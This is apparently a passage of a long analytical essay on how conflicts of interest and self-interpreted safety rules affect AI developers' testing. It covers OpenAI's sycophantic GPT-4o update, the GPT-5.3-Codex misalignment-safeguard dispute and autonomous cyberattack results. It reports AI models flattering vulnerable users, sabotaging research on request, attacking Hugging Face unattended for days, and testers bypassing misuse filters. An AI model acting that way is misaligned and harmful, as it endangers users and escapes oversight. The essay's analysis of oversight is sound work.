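In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The agents advised their clients in public, then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. A panel of eight professors had valued it at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of that. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

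Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed fee of $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could win up to $10 of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. A third experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agent and client knew each other. The sellers' agents again valued the company higher than the buyers' agents did, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients leaned toward them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

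If these results carry over, paying safety testers only in cash would not make them neutral, because they would still work for the company and beside the people who built the model. But the results don't show that stock is harmless. Only 56 agents took part in the test of pay, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and only a few dollars were at stake. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and we can't infer from it how $44 million would affect judgment.

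Students in these experiments also spent about an hour on an invented task, while a developer's testers work for months with colleagues who can challenge them. Test scores leave less room for interpretation than a vague file about a company. But some scores, like those of Claude Mythos 5.1, fall near a threshold and are open to argument, and the auditors and agents went wrong on evidence of that kind.

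### Why honesty and disclosure were not enough

The agents in the second experiment knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors'. About 57% took the bet, and 25% were right.

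Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for one side, the arguments for it come to mind more easily. People also tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public, and both processes can happen without anyone lying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), an earlier paper by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, calls the gradual version "moral seduction", in which professionals drift without noticing how compromised they have become. For an AI tester, this could mean approving one borderline result and then finding it natural to approve a slightly worse one in the next model.

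Warning people about the bias does not seem to help much. In one of the lawsuit experiments, researchers explained it to students before they made their guesses, and the students still disagreed as much. They apparently expected the other side to be biased but not themselves.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the participant guessed accurately suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the participant guessed high suggested about $20, and about $24 when the participants knew about this conflict. Perhaps the advisers felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or expected the participants to discount what they said. The participants did discount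 it, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

Most readers already know that Anthropic tests its own models and that its staff own stock. Repeating this in each system card would give readers a reason to be wary, but they would not know how much to discount the results, and staff might feel that disclosure was enough.

One remedy worked in the lawsuit experiments. Having students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating shrank the gap between the two sides' guesses from $21,783 to $4,674 and cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. A developer could likewise have the staff who favor release write the case against it before they see the final verdict. It could also have some graders score results without knowing whose model produced them, much like the students who learned their role late. These steps are easy, but nobody has shown that they work when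 colleagues have millions of dollars at stake.

### When the motive is the mission

A company's mission can bias its judgment, as money can. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Many employees joined because they believe in that purpose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

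Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that their own company is the most careful builder has an unselfish reason to release a model, because slowing down would let less careful rivals take the lead. The invented model from earlier is worth 2 to the firm and the public but has a 5% chance of causing harm of 50, so releasing it loses 0.5 on balance. Suppose that if the firm holds back, a rival will take its customers with a model that has a 6% chance of causing the same harm. That outcome is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so releasing the safer model, at −0.5, looks like the responsible choice.

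This argument works only if the firm is right about two things. First, it must be safer than its rival. Here the whole case rests on a difference of one percentage point, which no existing test could measure. Second, its release must replace the rival's. If the rival releases its model anyway, the public faces both risks and the expected harm rises to 5.5, so the firm has made things worse unless the second model adds a lot of value. People who are proud of their company are poorly placed to judge whether either condition holds.

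Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Kaplan may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But the change also suited a company that raised $30 billion that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, and Kaplan and the other founders may not know either.

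Commitment to the mission can also bias employees toward finding danger. An employee who has spent years worrying about catastrophe may read an ambiguous score as a warning. A more fearful team could have concluded from Mythos 5.1's "inconclusive" score on influence campaigns that the model had crossed a threshold. The lawsuit experiments give no reason to think that people with this bias judge evidence any better than people biased toward finding the model safe. Outside evaluators often come from the same circles as the companies' safety staff, so they may share this fear even if they own no stock in the companies.

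### Can mission restrain money?

The best argument for trusting a mission-driven company is that its staff would hate to cause the disaster they joined to prevent. Anthropic's founders and staff also chose a structure intended to limit the influence of money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect a majority of the board. Most of the directors deciding whether to delay a profitable model would therefore owe their seats to people with no stock in the company.

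The trust has less power than this suggests. On most other matters that go to a stockholder vote, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how that share votes. This separation of control from wealth is useful if the founders keep their pledges. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups own a great deal of stock. The legal duty to balance profit against the public good is also weak, because under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it, not the members of the public who would suffer from an accident.

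A mission also restrains the pursuit of money only when people can see that the two conflict. If staff believe that releasing the model serves the mission, and the release also raises the share price, they won't notice a temptation to guard against, whereas staff who cared only about money would.

### Staff who doubt their own models

Stock has plainly not made everyone optimistic. On November 24, 2026, five days after the listing, Madison Mills of Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources. Some of them think that researchers can solve the problem. Others want the companies to stop training new models, which could cost shareholders far more than a delayed launch. Before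 the listing, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Semafor reported in *How do you price the end of the world?*

This is good evidence that employees don't simply believe whatever pays them. It is weaker evidence that their companies' judgments are sound. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common the doubts are among thousands of staff. People with strong worries are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Acting on some of the doubts would cost staff little money, since one proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company and sell access through products for science and business.

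Resignations also make assessments more lenient, regardless of anyone's private bias. Each time a worried researcher leaves, the staff who remain to assess the next model are, on average, a little less worried.

The doubters don't make the final decision, either. Some told Mills they fear executives will choose profit over safety. At Anthropic, the seven founders, including the chief executive, each hold stock worth about $20 billion. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

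## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a launch over testers' doubts

OpenAI had released a model over its own staff's doubts long before the Axios report. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained itself briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, compared the second to the reports that engineers write after an outage.

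### Four days in April

The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

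Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The version that OpenAI restored was a March update that staff called GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" behavior, which was true only in comparison with the update it had just withdrawn.

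The two reporters found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for about four days, so it probably explains few of these cases, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. But a chatbot that agrees with everything is dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality.

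### How the flattery got in

OpenAI refines a model partly through reinforcement learning. The reward for each answer combines signals of whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages flattery.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

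An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users score the frank answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If users' scores make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If users' scores started with no weight and two changes each added 20 percentage points, each change would pass when engineers tested it separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

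### What the tests showed

Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users. The winner, which staff called HH, went through four kinds of checks before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed questions | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
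| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the last check, which OpenAI staff call a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

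OpenAI, however, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both versions could be literally true if the testers raised sycophancy on Slack but not in formal feedback. Still, a reader of OpenAI's account would think the testers were only vaguely uneasy, when some had apparently identified the problem.

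OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters say who made the final decision.

### Accurate evidence and a wrong verdict

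An outside auditor who checked every figure in April 2025 would probably have found them all correct. The automated tests did look good, and users in the trial did prefer HH. OpenAI's mistake was that the tests it used to decide on the launch didn't include one for sycophancy, although its researchers were already working on one.

The user trial could not fill the gap, because it measured what the training had rewarded. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model gets more thumbs-up ratings and a better trial result. OpenAI also admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

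Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to HH every day. People may return because a chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI had reason to know this from a month-long study of 981 people that it had worked on with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starting in the fall of 2024. Participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it does show that a rising return rate is not always a good sign.

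OpenAI gave the testers' doubts less weight because no measurements supported them. But they were "subjective" largely because OpenAI had not built a test for what worried the testers.

### Commercial interest or an ordinary gap

One explanation is that commercial interest shaped what OpenAI measured. By April 2025, the company treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success. A person who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that training on user feedback had produced a "wow" bump in daily users (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). According to passages of the article quoted in ziyunli's notes, this training had hardly improved prerelease versions on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using it because users liked the results, although some staff had warned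 that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

The other explanation is that this was an ordinary gap in testing that a neutral tester would also have missed. Sycophancy can arise in any model that learns from human ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models exploit "quirks in the human evaluators", and experts quoted in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) said there was no easy fix. Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio look mainly for catastrophic risks, so they would probably have missed it too. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it reserves outside safety testing for frontier models and risky new products.

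Two facts make the second explanation hard to accept in full. First, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a good one was possible, though this also shows that a company with products to sell may build such a test. Second, OpenAI had warnings in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The missing test may have begun as an oversight, but OpenAI's interest in growth helps explain why it was still missing in April. The decision to launch fits the experiments in which people read ambiguous evidence in favor of their own side.

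Internal records could show whether anyone had proposed making a sycophancy test part of the launch process, and whether managers had given it lower priority than work on growth. They could also show what OpenAI did with an update that testers liked but users did not return to. If the testers' praise was enough to launch such an update, OpenAI distrusted their impressions only when they conflicted with growth. If OpenAI held it back, the company may have trusted numbers over testers' impressions, whether the impressions were good or bad.

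If OpenAI has kept the versions that reached the user trial, it could also score them all with its newer sycophancy test and give them to outside testers who don't know which one won. If those testers noticed the flattery in HH, a neutral tester would have caught it before launch. If HH was both the most flattering version and the one users returned to most, the choice of measures decided the result.

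### Less time for testing

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline for the April update, and OpenAI could have held it back by keeping GG. By contrast, before the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. The company invited employees to a launch party before those tests began, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process."

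A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had decided not to do it that way again. Staff had rehearsed for weeks, and leadership had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. This was a sensible plan because it made a bad result much easier to act on. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some features for further safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* shows that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June, so some testing continued after the launch.

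OpenAI had promised more time for testing, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing unfinished snapshots of its models. OpenAI replied that these snapshots were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

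Automation may well explain part of the drop, and some testers had more time. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR had three weeks with o3 before its release that month. But METR described this as a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

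Another week of the same user trial would not have helped, because users would have kept praising the April update. A trial of several months might have helped, if it had shown users tiring of the flattery or coming to depend on it.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioral problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

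The test appeared with the next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5, so its test may miss kinds of flattery that the training score also missed, which makes outside evidence useful. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it failed to detect harmful patterns over long conversations. MIT researchers found it much improved in simulated crises.

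Commercial pressure soon returned. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects.

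OpenAI kept adding tests. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that poor answers to people in distress had fallen by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, as well as alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI has been less consistent about publishing a sycophancy score. The safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but readers of that chapter can't tell whether a flattering model would fail.

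In August 2025, OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team whose testers had objected in April, into Post Training, the larger group that refines its models (TechBriefly, *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training*, 2025). In 2026, the company put its safety teams under a head of research and safety, and Heidecke left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions, while critics replied that it would leave those staff less power to stop a launch (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The April update supports both arguments. The testers objected after training was over, so an earlier say might have helped. But they could not stop the launch, and they now belong to Post Training, whose work they would have to object to.

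OpenAI has since delayed training to improve its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did so after the attack on Hugging Face and early test results that pointed to a "Critical" cyber rating, which were much firmer evidence than the Model Behavior team could offer in April 2025.

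## GPT-5.3-Codex: a developer interprets its own safety rule

A written safety rule restrains a company only if someone can tell when the company has broken it. In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken one of its own rules. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work for long stretches unaided. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had skipped a safeguard that this rating required. It added that the release might break SB 53, a California law that took effect in January and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

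### The disputed clause

A table in OpenAI's framework lists what the company must do at each threshold. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated "High" in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer does not want, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. Internal deployment means OpenAI's own staff use the model, which puts a model skilled at hacking inside the company's systems.

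The Midas Project read the entry literally, to mean that because OpenAI had rated the model "High", it needed the safeguards before its staff used the model widely. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when "High" cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

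OpenAI had a basis for this condition before February. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the 2025 framework, in the neighboring column, which describes the risk that the safeguards address. If the risk arises only with autonomy, it is reasonable to think that the safeguards are needed only then.

The literal reading is still the better one. The safeguard column already contains one condition, "large-scale internal deployment", so the drafters could have added autonomy there too. An appendix to the framework also lists ways to meet the misalignment standard, and one is to show through autonomy tests that the model can't act on its own. On OpenAI's reading, that option would be almost useless, because a model without autonomy would never need to meet the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards as a probable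 consequence of a "High" cyber rating. Its writer had nothing at stake and took the clause literally ten months before the dispute.

Under the literal reading, OpenAI must install the safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks autonomy, whereas under its own reading it can wait to install them until there is evidence that the model has autonomy.

### What OpenAI knew and what it had in place

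OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of internal experts. The evidence on autonomy in its system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI described the runs as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing center, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model failed the scenarios that most required evading defenses, and it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by the security firm Irregular.

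OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was "High" in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. It also couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, but in that case it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. OpenAI had spent months preparing for the cybersecurity precaution.

That work went into stopping customers from misusing the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations with a two-stage filter, and required heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. Testers still found six methods that reliably got past the filter in 1,375 hours of testing, and the UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it could still catch offenders through their accounts.

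OpenAI had weaker safeguards against the model itself. Since about September 2025, it had monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes, so if the clause applied, OpenAI had probably not met it. The monitoring did suggest that the model was rarely misaligned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found little deception, but it found the model better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to.

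In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance". The model had completed the full testing process, and the Safety Advisory Group had agreed that it lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, responded that OpenAI was calling its rule ambiguous instead of admitting that the company had not followed it.

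### What SB 53 requires

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every three months it must send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that legislators removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The public therefore can't see the documents that would be most relevant to the Codex dispute.

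The law largely lets developers decide what goes in their frameworks. It does not set a capability level at which they must add safeguards, and it does not require an outside evaluator to check that they did. Developers must summarize any outside evaluations in their public reports, but they are not required to have any.

SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably protect a company that sincerely misread its own rule from a charge of misleading the public. But section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code makes a company's failure to comply with its own framework a separate violation, with no exception for good faith, so a company could owe a penalty for an honest mistake.

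Someone would first have to establish what the rule meant, and SB 53 does not assign anyone to do that before a release. After a release, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

### What the authorities have done

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court appears to have ruled on the clause.

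The attack on Hugging Face in July made the question more pressing. The models involved had worked without direction for about two and a half days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...* (2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training and testing run in which models could use tools.

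California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53, possibly because the state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models and SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

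No court has tested these allegations. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened inside the company, and a watchdog that reads system cards has far less information.

### Four jobs in one company

The Codex dispute was about how OpenAI interpreted its own safety rule, not about a biased test. Even if every score had been right, OpenAI would still have decided what it had to do in response. It writes the threshold, measures the model against it, interprets the wording and can amend it.

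A company that writes its own threshold can choose which dangers count and leave the inconvenient ones vague. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it made long-range autonomy a "research category", which it studies without a firm threshold. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected at the time that autonomy was advancing quickly and belonged at the top level. Ten months later, OpenAI made its duties depend on autonomy, which it had no good way to measure.

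A company that measures its own model chooses the tests and decides how much doubt is acceptable. OpenAI rated the model "High" without proof that it had reached that level, which was inconvenient for the company, but it also accepted weak evidence on autonomy, which worked in its favor.

Because the company also interprets the wording, it can decide what a rule means after seeing the result. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, so the drafter bears the risk of careless wording. OpenAI drafted the clause, discovered the ambiguity and resolved it in its own favor, with no counterparty who could object before the release.

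A company can amend its framework to remove a rule that it would otherwise break. OpenAI's leadership approves changes to its framework, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

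In May 2026, OpenAI also changed which document the law applies to by naming its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document repeats the "High" cyber threshold almost word for word as "Tier 2", but in it OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations and omits the disputed clause. The clause remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI broke the clause today, it could argue that it had not broken SB 53. Still, it is reasonable in itself to have a separate document for regulators.

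### Other companies' rules

Anthropic had made the same move shortly before SB 53 took effect. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's findings, reports that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law. Its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's pledge to pause, and it has since revised its threshold for automated AI research.

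Jared Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge was competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but he gives an insider's account of how a strict rule can distort the measurements it depends on, at least when the same company is responsible for both.

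In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

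### When a revision is justified

Developers wrote these frameworks before they had much experience of the dangers, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and promises to review it at least once a year. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on the best standards. Strict enforcement could also backfire, because lawyers will advise a company to make vague promises if it risks a penalty for breaking detailed ones. The thin legal documents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this is already happening.

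The timing of a revision is one clue to its motive. A company that changes a rule before testing a model can't know whether the change will help that model pass. OpenAI published its 2025 rewrite of the framework on April 15, the day before it released o3. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the new version stopped treating mass persuasion as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rewrite also gave AI self-improvement its own category, so OpenAI did not only relax its rules.

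A company could remove much of the doubt by judging the current model under both versions of the rule and publishing both results. If the model passes under both, the revision did not decide the release. If it passes only under the new version, the company should have to explain what it has learned since it wrote the old one. OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex would not have met that requirement. It appeared on the day of the release and offered only a view of what the rule's writers had meant, with no new findings about the risk.

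The changes that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after a public failure, look better. OpenAI now requires live monitoring when it trains or tests its strongest models with tools. The monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computing power being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to act, since state attorneys general were already demanding answers.

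OpenAI said it would build these safeguards into the Preparedness Framework. In February, it had promised to write the autonomy condition into the disputed clause. Its models have now attacked another company for more than two days without direction, so that condition would exempt few of the models it is likely to build next.

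## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating: why alarming and reassuring results deserve different weight

On September 1, 2026, seven months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is the top level of its Preparedness Framework, which none of its models had reached before, and the rating made more work for the company. In November it gave its GPT-6.2 models the same rating. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that support the rating for both versions of Astra. Until then, the public had little more than OpenAI's word, and how far to trust it depends on what OpenAI stood to lose or gain by raising the alarm.

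### The evidence behind the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical". The first is that the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

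Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen that benchmark's flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

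OpenAI could have found grounds to avoid the rating. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from Sol's 17%, but neither model solved any "Elite" ones. OpenAI could have cited the failure on Elite challenges, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. In February it had chosen the convenient reading of an unclear rule, but this time it did not.

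### The Institute's test

Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerned the first condition, breaking individual programs. The Institute tested something closer to the second. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in the Institute's earlier simulations, the designers left no weak route for the model to find.

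Each model started with a computer on the network and no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

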